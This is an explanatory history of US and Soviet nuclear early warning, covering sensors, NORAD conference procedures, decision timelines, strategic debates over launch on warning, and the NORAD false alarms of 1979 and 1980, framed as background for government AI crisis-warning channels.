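# Nuclear early warning, false alarms and the design of AI crisis channels

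## How does a missile warning become a decision to fire?

Nuclear early warning is the detection of an attack by satellites and radars before the weapons arrive. The United States and the Soviet Union each built a system for it during the Cold War, because a missile could fly from one country to the other in only about half an hour. The sensors were part of command and control, which is all the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons. Neither side ever attacked, but the equipment produced several false alarms, which are reports of an attack when none is under way. This history has become relevant again because governments are setting up lines to warn each other about serious accidents with artificial intelligence, and the urgent reports sent over those lines may also be wrong.

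Whether a false alarm can end in war depends on the steps between the sensor and the person who gives the order. The American steps of about 1980 are much better documented than the Soviet ones, partly because Congress investigated a series of false alarms in 1979 and 1980. Senators Hart and Goldwater, both members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, described each American step for the committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

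### From the satellite to the president

The first report of an attack would come from American satellites, which carried infrared sensors to detect the heat of a missile's burning motor. *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard, 1981), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, put the number of these satellites at three. Each stayed about 21,000 nautical miles above a fixed point on the Earth and could watch most of a hemisphere. The satellites gave the longest warning because they watched the launch areas themselves.

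Ground radars would detect an attack next, because they could cover only the corridors along which missiles would approach. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with stations in Greenland, Alaska and England, scanned for the Soviet Union's land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Newer radars called PAVE PAWS, in Massachusetts and California, scanned for missiles launched from submarines. Another radar in North Dakota would detect ICBMs only near the end of their flight.

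The Defense Department wanted two kinds of sensor to detect an attack before anyone treated it as confirmed. Under this rule, which it called dual phenomenology, the sensors must detect different physical effects, here the heat of a rocket motor and the radar echo of a solid object. Something that causes a false alarm in one is then unlikely to cause one in the other. In 1960, for example, the BMEWS radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, but an infrared sensor would have detected no rocket motors.

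The warning data went to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. One set of computers there processed it, and another put the results into messages and sent them on. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, called the message-handling part the most critical element of the whole computer system because all communications passed through it.

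NORAD was one of four command posts. The others were the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate to the Pentagon centre, buried in a mountain in Maryland. The satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars sent data directly to all four. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the result. Officers at the other three posts could therefore check NORAD's assessment of a submarine attack against the raw data, but they had only NORAD's analysis of what the BMEWS radars detected.

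When the data looked threatening, or merely odd, the four posts held a conference. There were three kinds, each involving more senior people than the last.

The missile display conference was a call among duty officers. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine ones in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, or nearly seven a day. Some followed only a change in how operators had set up a sensor. Officers convened another 78 in 1979 and 69 in early 1980 because a detection might have been a threat to North America. The conference ended when the NORAD commander judged whether there was a threat.

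If the commander thought a threat possible, the next call was a threat assessment conference, which added people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its members tried to work out what was happening and took the first steps to protect the forces, such as getting airborne command posts ready to take off. Hart and Goldwater listed four of these conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980. In a short memo, *Daily Report Item*, Colonel William Odom (1978) told his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, about the third such call that year, which had begun at 4:42 that afternoon and ended at 4:49, when NORAD traced the warning to a computer mistake at the North Dakota radar. Odom added that an attack had looked very unlikely from the start, because that radar was one of the last in the warning sequence.

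A missile attack conference would have brought in everyone, including the president. By October 1980 nobody had ever convened one.

Only the president could order the use of nuclear weapons. The order would travel as a coded emergency action message to the bomber crews, the submarines and the underground centres from which pairs of officers would launch the Minuteman, the main American ICBM. The codes let an officer verify that the president had authorised the order. Hamre and colleagues noted that the forces stood ready to carry out any correctly formatted message.

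### How many minutes each step took

An ICBM took about 30 minutes to arrive. Submarines could fire from much closer, and Hamre and colleagues estimated that a submarine's missiles would arrive in 15 minutes, or less against a coastal target such as Washington. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated that they would take 10 or 15 minutes to reach the other side's missile silos (*Interview with Richard Garwin*, War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, 1987).

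The amount of warning depended on the sensor. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records from a research institute at George Washington University, the satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' notice of an ICBM and the BMEWS radars about 15. The missiles also needed time to get away after the president had decided, and estimates of that time differ widely. In 1975 analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, thought that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the decision. The aerospace company McDonnell Douglas had earlier allowed fifteen minutes: four to transmit and decode the order and eleven for the crews to carry it out. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a leading critic of the system, told the National Security Archive (2019) that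 the company was mistaken and that a launch took three minutes at most.

With RAND's middle figure, the clock for the two kinds of attack runs roughly as follows.

| Event | Minutes after launch, ICBM | Minutes after launch, submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Within 5 | Shortly after launch |
| Radar detects the missile | About 15 | Within a few minutes |
| Last moment to order American missiles away before impact | About 23 | 3 to 8 |
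| First warhead lands | About 30 | 10 to 15, or less on the coast |

For an ICBM attack, this leaves about eight minutes between the radar's confirmation and the last useful order. Two conferences, a briefing and the president's decision had to fit into that time. Robert Gates, who served on the White House staff in those years and later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that the president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, which is consistent with this calculation. Blair's estimate would allow twelve minutes instead of eight, and the McDonnell Douglas estimate would leave none. The conference of June 1978 took seven minutes to establish that the report was a computer error, even though the officers doubted it from the beginning.

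A submarine attack was worse because there might be no time to do anything in sequence. During one of the false alarms of 1979, when a radar had reported a missile off the Oregon coast, Odom wondered what to do with the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Hamre and colleagues, who estimated the cost of several ways to improve the system, observed that spending more on warning would give the president more information but no more time.

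### False alarms and missed attacks

A warning system can fail by raising a false alarm or by not reporting a real attack in time (a missed attack). Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other.

The satellites measured an infrared source and compared it with the recorded signatures of Soviet missiles. But other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look much the same in infrared, Hart and Goldwater explained, so somebody has to choose how close a match is close enough. A strict standard excludes most natural sources, but it may also miss a real missile that burns a little differently from earlier ones or that a cloud partly hides. A loose standard catches that missile and many things that are not missiles. No setting removes both errors as long as the two kinds of signal overlap. Better sensors can reduce the overlap, and they did. In 1969 a White House analyst reported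 that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false, while the satellite then under development might produce one false alarm a year.

American designers favoured sensitivity because they thought missing an attack was worse than raising a false alarm. This led to many missile display conferences. Since real attacks are extremely rare (there has never been one), nearly all the alarms from a sensitive detector will be false, even if the detector is very good. None of the 147 possible threats that officers examined in those eighteen months was an attack. The three conferences made the false alarms tolerable because nearly every report ended at the missile display conference, when the NORAD commander judged that there was no threat. Only four threat assessment conferences followed in the same period.

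Dual phenomenology eases the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks but does not remove it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two sensors raises a false alarm on one day in a hundred and detects 95 of every 100 real attacks. Either sensor alone would give between three and four false alarms a year. If officers believe a report only when both sensors agree, and if the errors are independent, false alarms fall to one day in ten thousand, or about one in 27 years. However, the same rule confirms only about 90 of every 100 attacks, because a miss by either sensor prevents confirmation. Confirmation also takes longer, since officers must wait for the slower sensor, and with ICBMs the wait used up nearly half of the flight.

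That sum depends heavily on the errors being independent. McDonnell Douglas's analysts thought the chance of matching false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal". That may be true of the sensors themselves, but the data from both passed through the same computers in Colorado, and a fault there could produce false reports of any kind of missile while every sensor was working properly. The protection against such a fault was the direct feed from the satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars, which helped only if the officers on duty thought to check it.

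### Three ways to respond

A leader who fears a nuclear attack can wait out the attack, fire on warning or strike first. The damage a false alarm can do depends on which of these the leader is considering.

Waiting it out means retaliating only after the warheads have exploded. The leader then has no doubt that the attack is real, and a false alarm cannot start a war, although it may still send some bomber crews to their aircraft. But the attack may have destroyed many of the weapons the leader meant to retaliate with, as well as the means of sending the order.

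Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. American planners called their version "launch under attack", and it entered the war plan in the late 1970s. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically, but Strategic Air Command reserved "launch under attack" for a response that waited for confirmation of the attack. Under either definition, the decision depends on instruments, and nobody can reverse it after launch because missiles, unlike bombers, can't be recalled. A Carter administration critique argued that a president could decide within a few minutes but, as a matter of policy, "shouldn't" have to. Under Ronald Reagan's deliberately vague directive, the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning but would keep Soviet planners unsure of what it would do.

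The remaining choice is a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the other side's forces or leaders before they can respond. A leader who expects to be attacked might strike first, which strategists call pre-emption. Because there are no missiles in flight to detect, that decision rests on intelligence that the enemy is preparing to attack, for instance by dispersing its forces or raising their alert level. Planners called this strategic warning, and used tactical warning for sensor detection of an attack already on its way. Strategic warning can also be false, and radar can't check it. The first unified American war plan, which Dwight Eisenhower approved in 1960, had options for both pre-emption and retaliation.

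Far less is known about how the Soviet chain worked. The Soviet Union had its own warning satellites and radars, and the National Security Archive reads the thin evidence as showing that Soviet planners weighed the same three responses by the early 1970s. They doubted that a first strike could work because American forces were too widely dispersed, and at first they did not trust their warning systems enough to launch on a warning. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as those systems improved. Soviet leaders also worried that an American strike on Moscow would kill everyone able to give the order to fire. Their answer in the 1980s was a system called Perimeter. If nuclear explosions had occurred and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their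 silos. In principle, this eased the pressure to fire in the first minutes, but it left the decision to those few officers and automated much of the launch process.

### Accidents, unauthorised launches and inadvertent war

People often speak of "accidental nuclear war" as one danger. There are at least three, and they need different remedies.

In an accidental detonation or launch, the equipment fails without anyone having given an order, and the remedy is better engineering. On 10 January 1984 a guidance computer in a Minuteman III malfunctioned, and the operators received a message that the missile was starting its launch sequence by itself. Security forces hurried to park a truck on top of the silo, according to War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*. The officer in charge later denied any real risk, but a procedure for parking the truck existed.

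An unauthorised launch is a deliberate launch by someone who has no authority to fire. Codes, locks and the rule that officers work in pairs guard against it.

False alarms create the danger of inadvertent war, which leaders order because they wrongly believe an attack has begun or is about to begin. The weapons work as intended and every officer obeys a lawful order. Codes do not prevent such a war, because a president's order based on false information is still authentic, and the crews would carry it out. No one could recall the missiles after discovering the mistake, so any safeguard has to work earlier, while people are still deciding whether to believe the report.

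## Why were the systems built around a surprise first strike?

On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft made a surprise attack on the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. The United States had moved the fleet to Hawaii partly to deter Japan, and the Japanese could cripple it in a morning because so many ships were in one harbour. American nuclear planners of the 1950s remembered this and feared that the Soviet Union might do the same to their bomber bases.

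In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that uncertainty about the outcome might not deter a Soviet surprise attack. Soviet leaders who were losing a smaller war, or who expected an American attack, might think waiting was even riskier. Wohlstetter thought that military commentators who trusted uncertainty to deter the Soviets were repeating a mistake made before Pearl Harbor. He quoted the commander of British forces in the Far East, who told reporters four days before the Japanese attack that there was "a reassuring state of uncertainty in Japan".

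### A deterrent has to survive the attack

Wohlstetter had led a RAND study of bomber bases in the early 1950s. Bases near the Soviet Union brought short-range bombers within reach of their targets, but the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power there as at intercontinental range, and with much less warning. The Air Force decided to bring many of its bombers home and use the overseas bases mainly for refuelling.

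In his 1958 essay, Wohlstetter applied the same reasoning to deterrence as a whole. Most writers then believed that war had become suicidal once both countries had hydrogen bombs. The journalist Richard Rovere claimed that an attack would be folly even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles and the United States had ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere was assuming the ten bombers would reach their targets. Even if each stood at a separate base in a very strong shelter, its chance of surviving such an attack would be about one in a million. An attacker would care about the weapons that survived, since those gave the United States its ability to "strike second".

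Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force: it had to operate through years of peace at a bearable cost and without disastrous accidents, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its targets. A force that failed at any one of these could not be relied on to retaliate. Missile submarines, for example, would probably survive but might never receive the order, since the enemy could jam the signal or destroy the headquarters that would send it.

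The United States also could not simply buy more bombers. A squadron with its tanker aircraft cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a Soviet missile costing sixteen million might destroy it on the ground. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter thought the attacker would have a cost advantage of about ten to one.

In the worst case, each side could destroy the other's forces by firing first. Wohlstetter compared this to a gun duel in a Western, where waiting is the most dangerous thing to do. If both forces could survive a first strike, neither side would need to hurry, and accidental war would also be less likely. But he admitted that some protective measures, such as higher alertness and wider dispersal, increased the risk of accidents.

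When Air & Space Forces Magazine printed Wohlstetter's essay in 1959, the editors accepted that deterrence depended on what the country "would have left". But they concluded that American strength had to be "overwhelming", which was not quite his point.

### Two sides that fear each other

Wohlstetter had mentioned only briefly that the Soviet Union might attack out of fear. Thomas Schelling, an economist who also worked at RAND, made this the subject of *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). The paper begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think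 so.

Schelling wanted to know whether two rational governments could reach war by this route. In his first model, each government values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at h, being surprised at −h, and a simultaneous attack at 0. Each also knows that the other may attack irrationally or by accident, with probability p. Waiting has an expected value of (1 − p) − ph. Attacking has an expected value of (1 − p)h, because a government gains from surprise only if the other side does not attack. Waiting is therefore better as long as p is less than 1 − h. If a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, attacking is better only when the probability that the other side will attack exceeds 50 per cent.

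In this model, both governments attack once the danger to either of them passes the threshold. Below it, both wait, and fear doesn't build up gradually because each knows the other will wait.

The gradual build-up appeared in Schelling's model when he gave both sides warning systems that make mistakes. A system may mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. This puts the other government in more danger, so it has a reason to act on weaker evidence too.

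Whether this process settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. As an invented example, suppose each side raises its own risk of a mistaken attack by half a percentage point for every point of added risk it sees on the other side. If one side's risk initially rises by one point, it ends up about 1.3 points higher, and the other side's ends up about 0.7 points higher. If each side reacted by more than a point for every point, the risks would keep growing.

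Both governments have behaved reasonably but ended up worse off, so both would gain from agreeing to demand better evidence. In the symmetrical version of the model, the best agreement is to have no warning systems, provided that a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace. But neither side could check that the other was complying, because an outsider cannot see how long an officer will wait to be sure. Schelling therefore looked for steps that the other side could observe. For instance, the richer government might pay to improve the poorer one's warning system, or both might build forces that were bad at surprise attack.

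The model shows the direction of the pressure but not its size, because it does not specify how often a false alarm would lead to an attack.

### What the planners built

American planners spent heavily on warning systems even before the missile era. According to a history by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the Pentagon, the general feeling in the 1950s was that money was no object. Officials quickly approved the DEW Line, a chain of Arctic radars for detecting bombers, and several other very expensive projects.

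Ballistic missiles cut warning time to minutes, so the bombers had to be able to take off within that time. SAC kept some of them on ground alert, armed and fuelled with their crews nearby. In 1961 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Senator John Stennis that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess a warning, confer with the president, send the order and launch every alert bomber and some of the early Atlas missiles. The bombers could also take off on a doubtful warning and turn back.

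Bombers already in the air needed no warning. Wohlstetter found from congressional hearings that the average SAC bomber flew 31 hours a month, or about four per cent of the time, and often without bombs, though many people believed that a third of the force was always airborne. Keeping a third aloft would have been extremely expensive and would have caused more accidents. SAC did fly a small number of armed B-52s during most of the 1960s, but stopped in 1968 after one crashed in Greenland with four hydrogen bombs on board.

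The infrared satellites took longer because McNamara opposed them. In 1959 the scientist Jerome Wiesner had told Eisenhower that infrared warning could provide enough time to fire American missiles before Soviet ones destroyed them. In 1962 McNamara refused to deploy the first design. He thought it cost too much and duplicated other systems, and that early warning mattered less now that missiles were going into hardened silos. According to a witness cited by the National Security Archive, he was furious when General Bernard Schriever argued that the satellites would make launch on warning possible. McNamara said the United States would never launch on warning while he was in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to make sure that enough survived. A later design entered service in the early 1970s.

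Airborne command posts were a safeguard in case an attack destroyed the headquarters. From 1961 SAC always had a general in the air who could take over its forces. From the mid-1970s the president had a converted Boeing 747 at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, with a conference room for nine people.

### Authority given in advance

An attack might also kill the president or cut him off before he could give an order. In the mid-1950s Eisenhower gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States, and in late 1959 he approved broader instructions. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) contains the first documents to prove this. The historian William Burr's *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear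 Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001) contains the instructions themselves.

Under these instructions, the heads of SAC and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others, could use nuclear weapons if they had no time to consult the president or could not reach him. The permission covered a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault, nuclear or not, on large American forces abroad. Burr explains that if Soviet tanks had suddenly overwhelmed the American army in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. The permission would end as soon as the commander could contact the president or a successor.

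Eisenhower worried about mistakes, so he tightened the wording to keep anyone from assuming the authority to order nuclear use "through accident or misinformation". He thought extending it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. That secrecy helped keep allied governments from objecting, but it also made the instructions a weaker deterrent, since Soviet leaders could only guess that they existed. The instructions remained secret until the early 1980s. Blair's account of the later war plans implies that senior commanders still held some delegated authority at the end of the 1970s, so the rule that only the president could order nuclear use had an exception for much of the Cold War.

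### How launch under attack entered the war plan

McNamara's objection to launch on warning lasted less than twenty years. Launch on warning was a middle option between striking first and retaliating only after absorbing a first strike, which were both unattractive too. After being briefed in 1963 on an estimate that 30 million Americans could die in a nuclear war, John F. Kennedy said that pre-emption was "not possible for us". According to the National Security Archive, military planners considered it "wholly unacceptable" to absorb a first strike before retaliating.

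Planners at Strategic Air Command were considering launch on warning by 1968. They worried that Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman silos to stop the missiles from taking off. They thought launch on warning was the best military answer but recognised that it was politically unacceptable. In 1970 Paul Nitze, a veteran official then negotiating arms limits with the Soviet Union, saw three ways to deal with vulnerable silos. The United States could build its own first-strike force, adopt launch on warning or move all its missiles to sea. He called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis but thought the country might be forced into it.

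The argument that eventually prevailed was about deterrence. Harold Brown, a former Air Force secretary on the same negotiating team, pointed out that a Soviet attack on the silos would look much less attractive if the missiles might be gone before it landed. This could deter an attack even if the United States did not intend to launch on warning, as long as Soviet planners could not rule it out. RAND analysts followed this logic in 1975 when they recommended developing the ability to launch on warning without announcing it. They thought saving the missiles was not important enough to justify using it. The Air Force planned to demonstrate the capability by launching a Minuteman from California on a satellite's warning, but the deputy defence secretary cancelled the test.

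Brown became Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, and on 1 October 1979 a launch-under-attack option using only Minuteman missiles entered the war plan. Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wanted it removed. He argued in a memo that the warning system was "just not good enough", that the missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos", and that their explosions would destroy other American warheads arriving a few minutes later. The memo probably got no further than Brzezinski. In the 1980s planners added bombers and submarine missiles to the option.

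Launching on warning might not have worked anyway. In 1981 Pentagon analysts examined a hypothetical attack in which submarine missiles struck American command and control three and a half minutes after the first one left the water. No combination of equipment and procedure could assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order in that time. Against such an attack, the option carried the risk of a false alarm and had little benefit beyond whatever doubt it created in Moscow.

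### The same fear in Moscow

Soviet leaders were also afraid of a first strike. In a 1972 exercise, officers told them that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industry. The officers then asked Leonid Brezhnev to press a button. A general who was present remembered that Brezhnev "trembled" and asked the defence minister whether this was "definitely an exercise". The story comes from an American contractor's interviews with former Soviet officials about two decades later, published in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). The contractor concluded that American analysts had understated this fear, as the History News Network also reported. The same fear led the Soviet Union to search for signs of an American attack in 1981–83.

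The Soviet Union responded partly by making its missiles quicker to launch. State Department analysts told the Carter White House that up to 70 per cent of Soviet ICBMs could be ready to launch in about three minutes, although the missiles may not have reached that readiness until the early 1980s. The danger from American submarines increased in 1989 with the Trident II, which was accurate enough to destroy missiles in their silos. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculated in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that, by the mid-1990s, a Trident fired from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after Russian radar first detected the missile.

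Researchers still disagree about whether the Soviet Union intended to launch on warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes the entire Soviet command system as built on that principle. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in the Soviet forces, says the Soviet Union had no such posture. Soviet officials did discuss it. In 1970 their chief arms negotiator said that new warning systems would let a government launch its silo-based missiles before the enemy's attack landed. His American counterpart asked whether anyone should launch on signals that might be wrong, and a Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, told an American general that as a military man he should know the answer.

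The danger of false alarms depends partly on how large an attack the sensors had to report to trigger a launch. Forden and colleagues note that Russian experts have said their doctrine requires detection of a massive strike, while some Western analysts believe that less would be enough. If the Russian experts are right, a report of one missile or a handful should not have led to a launch.

Perimeter, often called a "doomsday machine", was a backup system for sending launch orders if the leadership had been killed. The National Security Archive, drawing on *The Dead Hand*, a history by the journalist David Hoffman, calls it semi-automatic. Despite the nickname, officers in a bunker still had to launch the command rockets. It is much less clear how freely they could have refused or how the system changed over time, and the Russian records that might show this are closed.

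Perimeter was probably less vulnerable to an ordinary false alarm than launch on warning was, because a faulty missile report alone would not have met its conditions. The remaining danger was that a few isolated officers might misunderstand what had happened, with no superior left to correct them.

### The case for preparing for surprise first

The best argument for this priority is that a missed attack could destroy the power to retaliate without any further mistake, while a false alarm could start a war only if people believed it and then chose to fire. The other side might also be more tempted to attack if it could see that a surprise strike would succeed. Schelling accepted this reasoning, even though he had shown how warning systems could make both sides less safe. He wrote that the danger of false alarms could not be pushed below a certain level "without incurring other dangers that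 outweigh it". According to *Reducing Accidental Launch Risk*, an article in *Science & Global Security*, both governments apparently decided that launch on warning was worth its risks or that they could manage those risks.

The argument was much stronger in 1958 than in 1979. When Wohlstetter wrote, the American deterrent consisted mainly of bombers on the ground. Twenty years later, many American warheads were on submarines at sea, so destroying every Minuteman would not have prevented retaliation. Henry Kissinger made this point to the National Security Council in 1975. Command and control was still vulnerable, but the 1981 analysis suggested that a faster launch would not solve this.

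Wohlstetter and Schelling had preferred forces that could survive an attack and so did not have to be used quickly. In his 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wanted forces that would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flashed. Launch under attack instead relied on firing missiles quickly because they might not survive. Brown's own officials called it "an interim measure" and said it could not replace making the missiles less vulnerable. Forty years later, Minuteman crews were still on alert to launch under attack.

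## What went wrong at NORAD in 1979 and 1980?

Before dawn on 3 October 1979, a radar falsely indicated that a submarine had fired a missile at the United States. Launch under attack had entered the American war plan two days earlier. Over the next eight months, NORAD's warning system produced several more false alarms, some of which showed more than a thousand missiles on screen. In the alarms of October 1979 and March 1980, the sensors were tracking real objects that posed no threat. The biggest alarms came from NORAD's own computers while the satellites and radars were detecting nothing.

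### Real objects that looked like threats

The October alarm came from a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon, which had picked up part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit. A warning computer uses a short stretch of an object's path to calculate where it came from and where it will land, and a falling rocket body can resemble an incoming missile. Hart and Goldwater found that the system reported a launch and an impact, neither of which happened.

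Odom joined the threat assessment conference at four in the morning. Later that day, Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the missile had been predicted to land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. The rules required the Pentagon's duty officer to start a more urgent call, known as NUCFLASH, to bring in Brzezinski, Harold Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer considered it but did not, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Waiting for the impact was a reasonable test for a single missile expected to fall into the sea, but it would have been useless against an attack on Washington.

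Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system". A few weeks earlier, the North Dakota radar had also reported a track with high confidence. The track was accurate, but the object was another piece of debris falling from orbit. Odom told Brzezinski that the White House could have put him and Carter on the line instantly, but that they would have heard only data too uncertain for anyone to make a confident decision.

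The alarm of 15 March 1980 began when the Soviet Union launched several real submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, to train its troops. Launches from there were not unusual. Early in a flight, the sensors can't fix exactly where a missile will land, so the computer calculates a range of possible impact points, called a threat fan. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The Pentagon convened the threat assessment conference at 9:32 p.m. on 14 March, Washington time. SAC had changed its readiness two minutes earlier, and the president's airborne command post at Andrews began to roll.

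Five minutes later the officers determined that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Hart and Goldwater counted four missiles, while Odom counted two. Odom thought the officers might have been able to avoid the conference but were prudent to call it. Neither he nor the senators reported any malfunction. The missiles were real, and for a few minutes the data did not rule out North America as their target.

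### Test data on the live screens

The alarm of 9 November 1979 was much larger. NORAD was still bringing a new computer system, called 427M, into full service and had to test its software. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test planned for that day was a simulation of World War III on an off-line backup system. Instead, the simulated attack appeared on the live displays in Cheyenne Mountain, and the system automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The screens showed 1,400 ballistic missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive.

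Harold Brown described what followed in a top-secret memo to Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, and the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, however, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed contradictions, because they also received data directly from some of the sensors. NORAD's staff began to notice them at about the same time. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and detected none. The satellites were also working and had detected no launches.

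The false data entered the system after the sensors' reports came in, so the data taken directly from the sensors was unaffected. The officers needed to check the sensor data because the software was meant to simulate a mass attack, and the false pattern might have looked real.

Brown told Carter that the officers had conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data reached the operational computers for three minutes, and that eight minutes passed between its appearance and NORAD's formal assessment that no attack was under way. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him on board.

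Many accounts add that the nuclear forces went on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes bomber crews going to their planes and missile crews on heightened alert, and Daryl Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association writes that both forces were on "full alert". But Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had a motive to play down the incident, but his memo is better evidence than the later accounts because he was writing secretly to the president about something that SAC's records could easily have disproved. The detail about bomber crews may come from June 1980, when SAC did send them to their planes.

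NORAD was using the attack software to test the 427M computers when it crossed into the regular warning display, and nobody could establish how. NORAD's engineers tried to repeat the failure, which involved a device called the Message Generator Recorder, but could not. In March 1980 NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote in a letter released by the National Security Archive that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. The familiar explanation, that someone at NORAD loaded a training tape by mistake, came from Pentagon briefings to the press, and the National Security Archive calls it a distortion.

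Brown's memo explaining the false alarm did not satisfy the White House. Carter wrote on it that this was "a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately", according to the source notes in *National Security Policy*, a collection of documents from his presidency published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, called the memo "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and complained that he couldn't tell from it what had happened. Senator Hart later asked NORAD why nobody had told the president or the defence secretary at the time. The officers replied that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false. Brezhnev, who had read that no senior official had been informed, sent Carter a protest.

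Brown had assured Carter that such an incident could not recur, because nobody would connect the test computer to the main system again without warning everyone first. Four months later, test data went out as real on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March the computer at the new PAVE PAWS radar in California, which was not yet in service, treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a test. A general was monitoring each test. Before the second, NORAD had given everyone involved 72 hours' notice and set up an open telephone line. Officers recognised both errors quickly, and no forces reacted. The new precautions did not keep test data out of the warning system, but they made it much easier to recognise.

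### Twos in place of zeros

The alarms of June 1980 had a different cause, a failing 46-cent computer chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The designers had given these messages the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. The chip was in a multiplexer, a small computer that formatted each message for transmission. When the chip began to fail, the multiplexer replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so a space that should have contained 000 might contain 002 or 200. The errors were random, so each command post could receive different numbers.

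On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody raised the alert, and NORAD began a technical investigation. The next failure began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June and lasted about half an hour. The times below come mainly from Brown's report to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

| Minutes after the first false display | Events on 3 June 1980 |
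|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles, and the number soon jumps to 200 |
| Less than 2 | SAC orders its alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the BMEWS radars |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles, and the duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| Soon afterwards | The Pentagon's display shows 220 ICBMs that have all already landed, and the duty officer moves to a threat assessment conference |
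| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

When the first missiles appeared on SAC's screens, its officers telephoned NORAD, whose staff said they had no sign of any launch. They were right, but they could not see what their own equipment was sending to SAC. The multiplexer changed the numbers after the data had left NORAD's main computer, and NORAD's display received its information by another route. In June, therefore, only the screens outside NORAD were wrong, whereas in November the false attack had appeared on NORAD's own screens.

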